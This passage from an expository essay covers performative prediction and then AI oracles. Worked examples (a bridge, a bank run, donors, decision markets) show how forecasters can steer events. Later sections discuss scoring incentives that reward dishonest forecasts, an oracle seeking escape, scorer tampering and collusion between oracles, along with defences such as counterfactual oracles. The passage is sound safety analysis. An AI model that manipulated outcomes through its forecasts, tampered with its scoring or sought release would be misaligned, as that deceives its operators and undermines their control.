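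The proof does need an algorithm with low regret, and without convexity there may not be one. Suppose the forecaster on the bridge may announce only 0 or 1. Every announcement is then wrong, with a loss of 1, but on any record of outcomes, either always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would have been right at least half the time. Every lottery therefore has a gap of at least 0.5, and the forecaster needs intermediate forecasts to do better. Farina and Perdomo also give an example with a full range of forecasts but a non-convex loss, in which no lottery has a gap below 1/4. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so these guarantees do not directly cover neural networks.

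### Follow-the-leader on the bridge

With squared loss, the forecast that best fits all past mornings is the fraction of them on which the bridge jammed. If the forecaster starts with 0, the first eight mornings go as follows.

| Morning | Forecast | Outcome | Jams so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Jam | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Clear | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Jam | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | Clear | 2 of 4 |
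| 5 | 1/2 | Jam | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 3/5 | Clear | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | 1/2 | Jam | 4 of 7 |
| 8 | 4/7 | Clear | 4 of 8 |

From the third morning on, the forecast is 1/2 on odd mornings and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) on even ones. (Farina and Perdomo's printed formula for this example never exceeds 1/2, but under their rule the bridge would then jam every morning and the forecasts would have to rise.) Gradient descent with the step sizes that give the faster rate produces the same forecasts.

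A lottery over the first 10 forecasts has a gap of about 0.19. The gap falls to 0.025 with 100 forecasts and to 0.003 with 1,000, compared with a guaranteed limit of 0.008. Half of the saved forecasts are just below the jump and half are at or just above it, so the learner has found the balancing lottery without being given the jump's location. The lottery's average loss also approaches 1/4, the lowest that any forecast can achieve here.

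The forecaster needs both the full history and the final lottery. Refitting only to the latest outcome yields the lottery between 0 and 1, with its gap of 0.75. A forecaster who uses the full history but keeps only the thousandth forecast will announce about 0.5005 every morning, so the bridge will always be clear and the gap will be about 0.25.

The same is true of a school district that draws one model and keeps it for ten years. All its data will be collected under that model, so another model may soon look better. To stay stable on average, the district has to draw again for each student or each year. Two students with identical records may then receive different forecasts, and only one may get extra help.

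### Reaching stability with fewer deployments

Follow-the-leader deploys a new model in every round, which may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their second method therefore learns as much as possible from each deployment.

1. Begin with a region containing every model that might serve as a rival.
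2. Deploy a model near the middle of the region, collect a batch of data, and estimate the slope of the loss at that model.
3. Discard all rivals on the uphill side. Because the loss is convex, they would have done worse than the deployed model on those data.
4. Repeat until the region is tiny. By then, every possible rival fails to beat at least one of the deployed models by more than a small margin.
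5. Without deploying anything further, calculate odds for the deployed models so that no rival beats their weighted average by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem, which also underlies Foster and Vohra's result on calibration, guarantees that such odds exist.

With a single parameter, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range of forecasts. On the bridge, a forecast of 0.5 leads to a jam, so the forecaster discards all lower forecasts. A forecast of 0.75 leads to a clear morning, so they discard all higher ones. They continue with 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and the seventh forecast is about 0.508. A lottery with nearly equal odds on 0.5 and 0.508 has a gap of about 0.004. Follow-the-leader takes about 770 mornings to reach a gap that small.

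For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where ε is the gap the forecaster will accept. Halving ε therefore adds deployments roughly in proportion to d, whereas the limits for gradient descent imply that halving ε doubles or quadruples the total. The lottery contains no more models than there are deployments. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about d/ε² data points in total, or d/ε if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo don't know whether it could work with less data.

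They do show that the number of deployments is close to the minimum when ε is small. Some problems of finding a stable mixture amount to minimising an unknown convex function, where each deployment reveals the function's value and slope at one point. Known limits for that task imply that, when ε is below a constant divided by d, any method, even one that chooses its deployments at random, must sometimes make a number of deployments proportional to the smaller of 1/ε² and d log(1/ε).

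### When one model can replace the lottery

If the data respond weakly, the district may not need to keep drawing models at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that when ρ is at most 1, it can average the parameters of the models in a suitable lottery to get a single model that is just as stable. Ordinary retraining slows down as ρ approaches 1 from below, but the work needed to find the lottery and average its models does not depend on how close ρ is to 1, and the method still works when ρ is exactly 1.

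The lottery must meet a stricter condition than the one above. Let g(θ) be the slope of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces. For every rival θ′, the average of g(θ) · (θ − θ′) over the lottery must be at most ε. This product uses only the slope to estimate how much the loss on that data would fall if θ′ replaced θ, and for a convex loss the estimate is never too low. The method with few deployments produces lotteries that meet this condition.

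An example in their paper shows why the stricter condition is necessary. If a forecast of p always leads to an outcome of 2p/3, the response is gentle and continuous, and the only correct forecast is 0. A lottery that announces 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4 produces outcomes of 0 and 2/3, with an average of 1/2. The lottery's average squared loss is 1/12, the same as that of the best single forecast for those outcomes, 1/2, so the lottery is exactly stable by the ordinary definition. But its average forecast is 3/4, and announcing 3/4 every time would produce an outcome of 1/2.

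The lottery also shows that ordinary stability does not guarantee calibration. Three-quarters of its announcements are too high by a third, and its average forecast is well above the average outcome, so it would fail even the simplest of Perdomo's calibration tests. It counts as stable because the definition compares it only with single forecasts, and any single forecast has to cover two different outcomes.

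Because of the same limitation, the lottery between 0.50 and 0.52 counts as nearly stable, even though the traffic can be predicted exactly from the number drawn.

Above ρ = 1, averaging the forecasts can destroy stability even if the lottery meets the stricter condition. The two bridge forecasts average 0.51. Announcing 0.51 every morning keeps the bridge clear and gives a gap of 0.26, so here the forecaster needs the lottery for stability.

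### Several forecasters and long memories

Traffic on a road may depend on predictions from several navigation companies, each with its own model and data. Earlier convergence results for this case required the square root of the sum of the companies' squared ρ values to be below 1. A hundred companies with a ρ of 0.1 each would fail this test.

Farina and Perdomo remove the condition. If every company runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the history of all their models forms a stable mixture, meaning no company would have done better on its own data with a single model. The proof is the same as before, applied to each company separately. But the lottery draws one round from the history, and every company has to redeploy its model from that round. If the companies draw independently, they may combine models that were never in use together, and the guarantee no longer applies. Competing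 companies would therefore need to coordinate their draws.

People may react to past models as well as the current one. A listener's taste in music, for example, may depend on years of recommendations. Farina and Perdomo prove that even if the response depends arbitrarily on the entire history, a no-regret learner's average loss on the data it encounters still approaches that of the best single model for those data. This result is weaker because it covers only the sequence of models that the learner deployed. Drawing an old model and deploying it again could produce different data, since the listeners have changed.

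### Stable models that perform badly

A stable model fits the data it produces, but another model might produce data with a much lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that, if the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Ks/γ of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful when K and s are small, but otherwise it may be larger than the distance between any two possible models.

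*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed how bad a stable model can be. In a simple version of its example, a music service chooses how heavily to promote a band, θ, from 0 to 10. Promotion creates interest, so listeners' interest z is 0.8θ. The service's loss is θ²/2 − θz, the cost of promotion minus the income from it. If z were fixed, the best choice would be θ = z.

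Suppose the service starts at θ = 10, where interest is 8 and the loss is −30, a profit of 30. Based on these data, cutting promotion to 8 would appear to raise the profit to 32. But after the cut, interest falls to 6.4 and the profit is only 19.2. Retraining on the new data cuts promotion to 6.4, which lowers the profit to about 12.3. Each retraining appears to be an improvement on the latest data but reduces the actual profit. The process converges to θ = 0, the only stable model, where the profit is zero. This is the worst model available, and the starting model was the optimal one.

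Here ρ is 0.8, so the 2020 theorem guarantees that retraining will converge. Miller and colleagues show that the same thing happens in their example whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1, and that widening the range of possible models can make the loss from choosing the stable one arbitrarily large. The distance limit from 2020 is too loose to help here, because it allows the two models to be 16 apart on a scale of 10. No-regret learning does not help either, because a service that retrains on all its past data still drifts towards zero, only more slowly.

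A service that wants the optimal model has to learn how interest depends on promotion. Miller and colleagues propose estimating this response first and then choosing the model that would do best if the estimate were right. The service could learn from a few experiments at different levels of promotion that interest is 0.8θ, and then calculate that full promotion is best. Miller and colleagues also show that, under an additional condition on how the data respond, the loss after deployment is a convex function of the model when ρ is at most 1/2. The service could then find the optimum by making small changes to the model and measuring the loss after each one.

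In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider the optimum usually the more desirable target, but point out that finding it generally means exploring how the data respond to every model. No-regret learning avoids this exploration but guarantees only stability. Farina and Perdomo leave open which natural conditions would make stable models optimal as well.

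When several forecasts are stable, the learner's starting point may determine which one it reaches. Suppose a pollster covers a series of elections like the earlier bandwagon example, where forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would all come true. After the first election, the pollster always forecasts the average of the past results. If the first forecast is 30 per cent, the candidate gets 20 per cent, and every later forecast and result is also 20 per cent. If the first forecast is 70 per cent, every result is 80 per cent. The pollster has almost no regret in either case, although the first forecast was only a guess.

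## Whether random outputs stop an AI oracle from steering events

The pollster in that example decides elections by accident. An AI oracle, a system restricted to answering questions and making forecasts, might steer events more systematically. If its designers reward accuracy, it could learn to give whichever forecasts make the world easiest to predict. Making its output partly random might stop it from consistently pushing events in one direction.

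### The worry about accurate oracles

Some safety researchers like oracles because a system that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that acts. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that an oracle can still manipulate the world through its answers. If investors trust an oracle's stock market forecasts, they will buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast would prove correct. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy then favours the more predictable future. Hudson and Treutlein warn that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. The designers could tell the oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity, but they would then have to specify what is better, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

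Abram Demski explored the same worry in a 2019 story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that a learning algorithm may never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could keep cycling between forecasts instead. Demski did not intend any character's view to be the correct one, because he was very uncertain himself.

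Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* shows that a forecaster who aims only at accuracy can have a huge effect. In its example, a donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 asks you to predict the donation, then pays £1 less than you predict. The only accurate prediction is zero, so you get nothing. If the donor instead pays £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

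Armstrong accepts that few real donors are so sensitive to predictions. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If an AI predicts that a company will make no profit next year, the owner may close it, which makes the forecast true. If the AI predicts a profit of ten times the company's value, the owner may put everything into one risky project, because nothing else could earn so much.

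These arguments assume that training rewards the system for the effects of its forecasts. Whether training produces a system that steers events is a separate question from what such a system would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes a design meant to have no stake in outcomes, accepts that choosing between versions of a system by their accuracy after deployment would create pressure to steer the world, but argues that training on a fixed dataset gives no reward for manipulating data that people collect later.

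### The bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster who knows how people will react and maximises the expected score. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

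R(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared loss. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
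| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score because both leave the same amount of uncertainty. But the AI earns most by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946, so the forecast is about five percentage points too high. The incentive is similar at the low end, where a forecast of 0.03 earns more than 0.1. The high forecast earns more than the low one because it makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

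The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if an event given probability 0 occurs, which rules out a forecast of 1. The best forecast under this score is about 0.97, which still produces a run with probability 0.94.

The designers could favour the safe outcome by adding a bonus of 0.1 to the quadratic score when there is no run. The rule would still be proper because the bonus depends only on the outcome. The best forecast would then be about 0.03. But for every question the oracle answers, someone would have to decide which outcome gets the bonus.

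### Why honest forecasts rarely score best

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a lower expected score than the honest one, the graph of G curves upwards. A fixed point between two others, such as 0.6 in the bank example, therefore scores less than at least one of them.

The same curve explains why the best forecast is usually dishonest. If that forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the response and the score are smooth, it satisfies

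p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error. On the right, R′ measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, G′ how much the forecaster gains by moving the outcome, and G″ how heavily the rule penalises inaccuracy. The error is zero only if the response or the honest score is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a sufficiently varied collection, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being a fixed point. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are an exception. If announcing that a run was certain made it certain, that forecast would be both honest and best.

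Under the quadratic score, the formula gives an error of R′(p) × (p − 1/2), which explains the exaggeration of nearly seven percentage points in the earlier biased-coin example. That coin had only one fixed point, so the incentive to exaggerate doesn't depend on having several fixed points to choose from.

If the slope of the response never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best forecast's distance from it is at most the error bound for that score divided by 1 − L.

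For events with two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designers like. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose honest score grows exponentially, so that G′/G″ is a constant 1/K and the error is at most L/K. In the bank example, L is about 1.25, so K = 125 keeps the error within one percentage point. The best forecast and the probability of a run are then both about 0.91. The forecast is almost honest, but a run is still likely because this rule gives higher scores at higher fixed points. A mirror image of the rule would lead to a forecast near 0.1.

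The exponential rule is also impractical. With K = 125, the penalty for the same small misreport is about a billion times larger when the true probability is 2/3 than when it is 1/2, so a system trained on it might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such strong guarantees has a similar problem, even if we consider only probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

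With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength L. The proof uses a response in which misreporting in one direction moves the outcome in another direction, where honest forecasts score higher. With two outcomes, there is no second direction to exploit. With three or more, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to L, so designers have to limit the oracle's influence to make it more accurate.

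Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large forecast errors could be under the quadratic score. For two outcomes, they used straight-line responses with slopes between 0 and 1. The worst error matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 1/2, where it reached 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes it fell, because forecasts can't go beyond 0 or 1 and the outcome follows the forecast more closely.

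The simulations with five outcomes used 1,000 random linear responses, and the best forecast was found for 948 of them within a time limit. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal odds on all five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the response (0.31). Real audiences may react quite differently, but the simulations show that large errors don't require an unusual example.

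### The case for random outputs

Randomising forecasts might reduce steering even if it doesn't make them more accurate. An oracle that always gives the highest-scoring forecast pushes every event towards predictability, and these pushes may add up over thousands of questions, whereas the effects of independent random choices have no common direction. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that an oracle that reaches a fixed point without selecting it for an objective could be safer than one that compares the consequences of different fixed points.

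Work on AI systems that act offers a more developed argument for randomness. A quantiliser picks at random from the better options in a trusted collection instead of always taking the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random draw is very likely to be safe, whereas a search for the apple with the highest score might pick a bad one if the scoring is faulty.

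*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a version of this for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. The agent first visits every situation, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward was above a threshold, and stays there. If situations with truly high rewards greatly outnumber the corrupted ones, the agent will probably do reasonably well. Two simpler ways of randomising don't give comparable guarantees: soft-max, which gives higher odds to options with higher scores, and epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the best-scoring option and occasionally a random one.

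The bank example can show how different kinds of randomness would affect an oracle. The calculations in the rest of this section use Oesterheld and colleagues' response function but do not appear in their paper.

### Letting the oracle choose its own lottery

Suppose the AI may use any lottery to choose its forecast, and readers react to the number drawn. The lottery's expected score is an average of the scores of its forecasts, so, as in the bridge example, it cannot beat the best single forecast. An AI that maximises its score will always announce that forecast. In the bank example, it will always announce that a run is certain, as it would if it could not randomise.

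Unlike a player in Matching Pennies, the AI gains nothing from being unpredictable, because readers see the forecast before they act. If readers instead knew only the odds of each forecast and reacted to the average, randomising would give a worse quadratic score than announcing that average. The outcome would be the same, but the spread of forecasts would add to the loss.

An AI might randomise between two forecasts with exactly equal scores, but it would have no reason to prefer even odds to any others. A tiny change in how the outcome responds to the forecast would also break the tie. Allowing a score-maximising AI to randomise therefore does not restrain it, and the designers would have to impose the randomisation.

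### Adding noise to the forecast

The designers could let the oracle choose a number c but publish c plus random noise. The probability of the event would then change more smoothly with c, because it would depend on the average reaction to a range of published numbers.

Noise works well in the threshold example. Suppose the published number is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.1 of c, and the designers score the oracle on c itself. For c between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of a jam is 3 − 5c and the expected squared loss is

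1/4 + 11(c − 1/2)².

The loss is even higher outside this range, so the best choice is c = 1/2, and the bridge jams half the time. Without noise, the best forecast was also 1/2, but it guaranteed a jam. The noise therefore makes the oracle's own number match the true probability of a jam, even if the oracle maximises its score. Commuters who hear the published number can still tell for certain whether the bridge will jam.

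In the bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes a number that is 0.1 above or below c with equal odds, and c must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the published number is a valid probability. There are still three fixed points for c, but they are closer together, at about 0.13, 0.62 and 0.85. The best choice is c = 0.9, which gives a run with probability 0.88. It scores only 0.005 more than the best low choice, compared with 0.048 more without noise. The noise greatly reduces the incentive to cause a run, but a system that maximises its score will still choose c = 0.9.

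With more noise, the oracle makes the opposite choice. If the published number is 0.16 above or below c, and c must lie between 0.16 and 0.84, the oracle does best with c = 0.16. The probability of a run is then 0.17. Whoever sets the amount of noise can therefore decide whether the bank is likely to survive. They would need to know the response function to choose the safe amount deliberately, but if they knew it, they could publish a low forecast themselves. The extra noise also makes the forecast less informative, since readers would see either 0 or 0.32.

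In Armstrong's donor example, noise does not bring the forecast closer to the original cheque. If the published prediction is up to £100 above or below the oracle's number, the average payment is still £1 below that number, so a forecaster who keeps correcting the error still drifts downwards. Armstrong also considers a different kind of imprecision, in which any prediction within £1 of the payment counts as correct. Every prediction from zero to £2,000,000 is then correct, and the average of these is £1,000,000. He points out that this is a coincidence, because the donor could have written the original cheque for any amount without changing which predictions count as correct.

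### Drawing a fixed point by lot

A third possibility is to find all the fixed points and draw one at random. The AI then has no say in which one it announces, and every forecast it gives is honest. For the bank, equal odds on 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 give an average run probability of

(0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.53.

With a hundred separate banks like this one, the lottery would lead to about 53 runs. The score-maximising AI would cause about 95, but there would be only about ten if a newspaper always announced 0.1. The lottery removes the AI's preference for a run, but depositors still react to whatever number is announced.

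Even an arbitrary forecast can affect what people do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two, while an AI predicted their choices. In some conditions the AI always made the same prediction, without telling participants. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly as participants changed their behaviour, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly the same.

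It is also unclear which lottery would count as neutral. An even lottery between only the lowest and highest fixed points gives a run probability of 0.5. Another method picks a starting forecast uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and corrects it repeatedly until it settles. Starting points below 0.6 lead to 0.1 and those above it lead to 0.9, so the average run probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Neither method uses the bank's survival as a criterion, but they produce runs at different rates.

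Quantilisation does not ensure that a run is unlikely either. Suppose the AI draws uniformly from all forecasts with a score of at least 0.82, which are those from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. Half the draws are then high, and the average run probability is about 0.51. Soft-max can be worse. If the chance of announcing a forecast is proportional to e^(100 × score), the AI is about 120 times as likely to announce 1 as 0.03.

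A quantiliser is much safer if it starts from a good base distribution. Suppose it draws from forecasts like those of cautious human analysts, with half at or below 0.1 and one in a hundred at or above 0.9. After discarding those that score below 0.82, it would give a high forecast about 2 per cent of the time. Most of the protection comes from the analysts' habits, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where to get such trusted distributions.

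The base distribution matters even more when some self-fulfilling forecasts are bizarre. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which are the alphabet positions of the letters in "SUPERINT". This suggests building a superintelligence, which then earns exactly the predicted profit. An AI could find this forecast by searching for numbers that would come true, even if it had no goal of building anything. Choosing at random among all such numbers would be safe only if the dangerous ones were rare, and nobody knows whether they are.

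If the designers can list the fixed points and recognise the dangerous ones, they can exclude those, but then they may as well choose the best remaining one rather than pick one at random. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes this approach, using explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. A lottery is more attractive when people can't agree on the criteria or don't trust whoever would apply them. But with a lottery, the oracle still publishes a forecast that can cause a run, whereas a counterfactual oracle uses chance to decide whether anyone sees the forecast.

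## Randomising whether a forecast is used

A forecaster cannot steer events with a forecast that nobody reads. The operators of a counterfactual oracle therefore read most of its answers but leave a few, chosen at random, unread, and reward it only for its scores on those few.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes three pessimistic assumptions about the oracle: it is extremely intelligent, it wants to escape its operators' control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead a reader to release it. Such an oracle would be safe if nobody ever read its answers, but it would also be useless.

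1. The operators ask about a quantity F, such as a share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With a small probability ε, an erasure occurs and no human sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle with S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

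The oracle's expected reward for answering o is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0.

Only the first term depends on o. After an erasure, nobody reads o, so it cannot affect F, and a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for an honest answer. The oracle's best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer, however small ε is. The oracle gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

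In the bank example, an AI scored on published forecasts would make a run almost certain. Suppose a run has probability 0.2 when nobody reads a forecast. A counterfactual oracle that announces p has an expected squared loss of (p − 0.2)² + 0.16 after an erasure, so it announces 0.2. When depositors read that number, the probability of a run is about 0.16, according to the response function.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to it. When they don't read the answer, no arrow leads from it to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

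Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody saw the prediction. Its error on those predictions fell to zero, but its average squared error on published predictions levels off at about 19 if the questions cover all the companies equally. For example, the network learned to predict 6 for a company that would have earned 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

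### Keeping the unread answers separate

The argument fails if an unread answer can still affect the world or its own score. Some commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* worry that a capable system might tamper with the machine that computes the score. Comparing a stored number with an independently recorded outcome leaves less room for tampering than using a human judge, but the machine is still a physical object that the system could interfere with. The post also says that an oracle might give answers that suit a hostile group because it expects that group to take over the scoring.

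Other oracles can also undermine the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle accounts for this possibility, it might predict what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer.

A commenter on the same post describes a similar problem when oracles have separate owners. Suppose ten investment firms each have an oracle that forecasts the same share price, and each firm independently erases 1 per cent of its oracle's answers unread. When one firm erases an answer, there is a 91 per cent chance (0.99⁹) that the other nine have all read theirs. If the oracles are alike, each can learn from its scored answers that a certain kind of forecast comes true, because the other oracles' forecasts make it come true. The firms could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that they erase either all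 ten answers or none.

### The wait for a hundred scored answers

If the probability of erasure is 1 per cent, the operators need an average of 100/0.01 = 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers. The number varies by about 1,000 in either direction, and they would need about 11,700 questions for a 95 per cent chance of getting 100 scored answers. Raising the probability to 10 per cent would cut the average to 1,000 questions. In both cases, the operators never get to read the 100 scored answers, so raising the probability shortens the wait without changing how many answers they lose.

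Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow the operators to ask many questions at once and add up the scores. With 100 questions in each session, one erasure would provide all 100 scores, but the operators would still wait an average of 100 sessions for it. The scores would all come from the same period, so the oracle would probably learn less from them than from scores spread over several years.

Scoring so few forecasts gives the oracle little to learn from and the operators little evidence of how good it is. If the event happens after half of 100 unread forecasts, the operators know its true frequency only to within about ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Scoring all 10,000 forecasts would reduce that margin to one point, but would also restore the oracle's incentive to steer events.

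Paul Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the scheme is close to ordinary practice. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples before they release it, then keep collecting examples because the old ones become less relevant. A counterfactual oracle could likewise learn mostly from past events, which its answers cannot affect, and use the erasures to stay up to date. Because the draw comes after the oracle has answered, the scored answers are a fair sample of all its answers. A system that behaves badly on one question in 50 has an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 scored answers, although a much rarer fault would probably go unnoticed.

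Two other designs avoid real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. The operators can therefore read every answer, but the design depends on that model being right about what would happen if they didn't. The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead uses a fixed training dataset. The developers may add later events to the dataset for a future system, but only as ordinary observations. Some of those events will reflect the influence of earlier forecasts, so the future system has to learn to distinguish that influence from other causes.

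### When the forecast chooses the action

Erasure does not help with every question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle has an incentive to answer "Will this treatment work?" accurately only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Anyone who uses forecasts to choose between actions has the same difficulty, because they see only the result of the action they take.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast what would happen after each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all payments for forecasts about the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can reward lying. For example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current forecast is a 60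 per cent chance for A and 80 per cent for B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent.

Suppose the manager pays experts $10,000 times the amount by which they reduce the squared loss. If the expert raises A's forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 and the manager hires A, the expert gains $700 if A is on time and loses $1,300 if A is late. By the expert's own estimate, this is worth

0.7 × $700 − 0.3 × $1,300 = $100.

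But after an honest report the manager hires B and cancels the payments for A, so the expert gets nothing. If the expert also claims that B has only a 65 per cent chance, the manager hires A, whom the expert believes to be the worse developer, and the expert can expect to earn the $100.

The incentive can be even more perverse when the expert has bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the market estimates a 2/3 chance of profit for a solar investment and a 2/5 chance for a wind investment. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and pays nothing for the warning about solar. The expert can earn more by claiming that wind is hopeless, because the company then invests in solar and the expert is rewarded for correctly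 doubting it.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honest forecasts strictly best in a decision market if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability. Suppose a manager will certainly not hire candidate A, and two experts disagree only about A. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both experts, so the same reports are best for both. But their honest reports differ, so honesty cannot be the unique best choice for both.

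### Random decisions and scaled payments

The 2011 paper's remedy has two parts. The decision maker gives every action some positive probability, and divides the payment for a forecast by the probability of the action it concerned. If action a has probability d(a), and the expected payment for the forecast about it would be s(a) if someone took that action, the expert's total expected payment is

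Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so experts can't gain by changing them. Each expert expects to earn as much as if the decision maker could take every action and score every forecast. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question could be chosen, and the assistant divides the mark by the chance of choosing that question, students can expect the same total as if the assistant had marked everything. They therefore have no reason to neglect questions that are unlikely to be marked.

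Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other developer 1 per cent of the time. The table shows what the expert can expect to earn.

| Manager's rule | Honest report: A 70%, B 80% | False report: A 70%, B 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favourite | $0 | $100 |
| Hire at 99 to 1, ordinary payments | $1 | $96.75 |
| Hire at 99 to 1, payments divided by probability | $100 | −$125 |

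Random hiring alone barely changes the incentive to lie. If the manager also scales the payments, the expert loses an expected $225 by lying about B. After the lie, the manager would hire B only 1 per cent of the time, but would multiply the expert's loss by 100 whenever B was hired.

The scaling also makes an honest expert's payment very uncertain.

| Developer hired | Result | Probability | Payment |
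|---|---|---|---|
| B | Either | 99% | $0 |
| A | On time | 0.7% | +$70,000 |
| A | Late | 0.3% | −$130,000 |

The expert's average profit per decision is still $100, but the standard deviation is about $9,200, ten times what it would be if the manager always hired A and made ordinary payments. An expert would need to advise on about 8,500 such decisions before their expected total profit equalled its standard deviation. The incentive to be honest also depends on experts caring only about their average payment. Many people would refuse to take part if they had a small chance of owing $130,000.

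The manager also needs a large budget. Chen and colleagues divide the largest ordinary payment for an action by the budget to get the lowest probability that the decision maker can afford to give that action. If the market opened at 60 and 80 per cent and closed at 70 and 80, the largest ordinary payment for A is $700. A manager with $70,000 can hire A with a probability as low as 1 per cent, but with $7,000 the probability must be at least 10 per cent. As the probability approaches zero, the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit.

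### Taking a bad option on purpose

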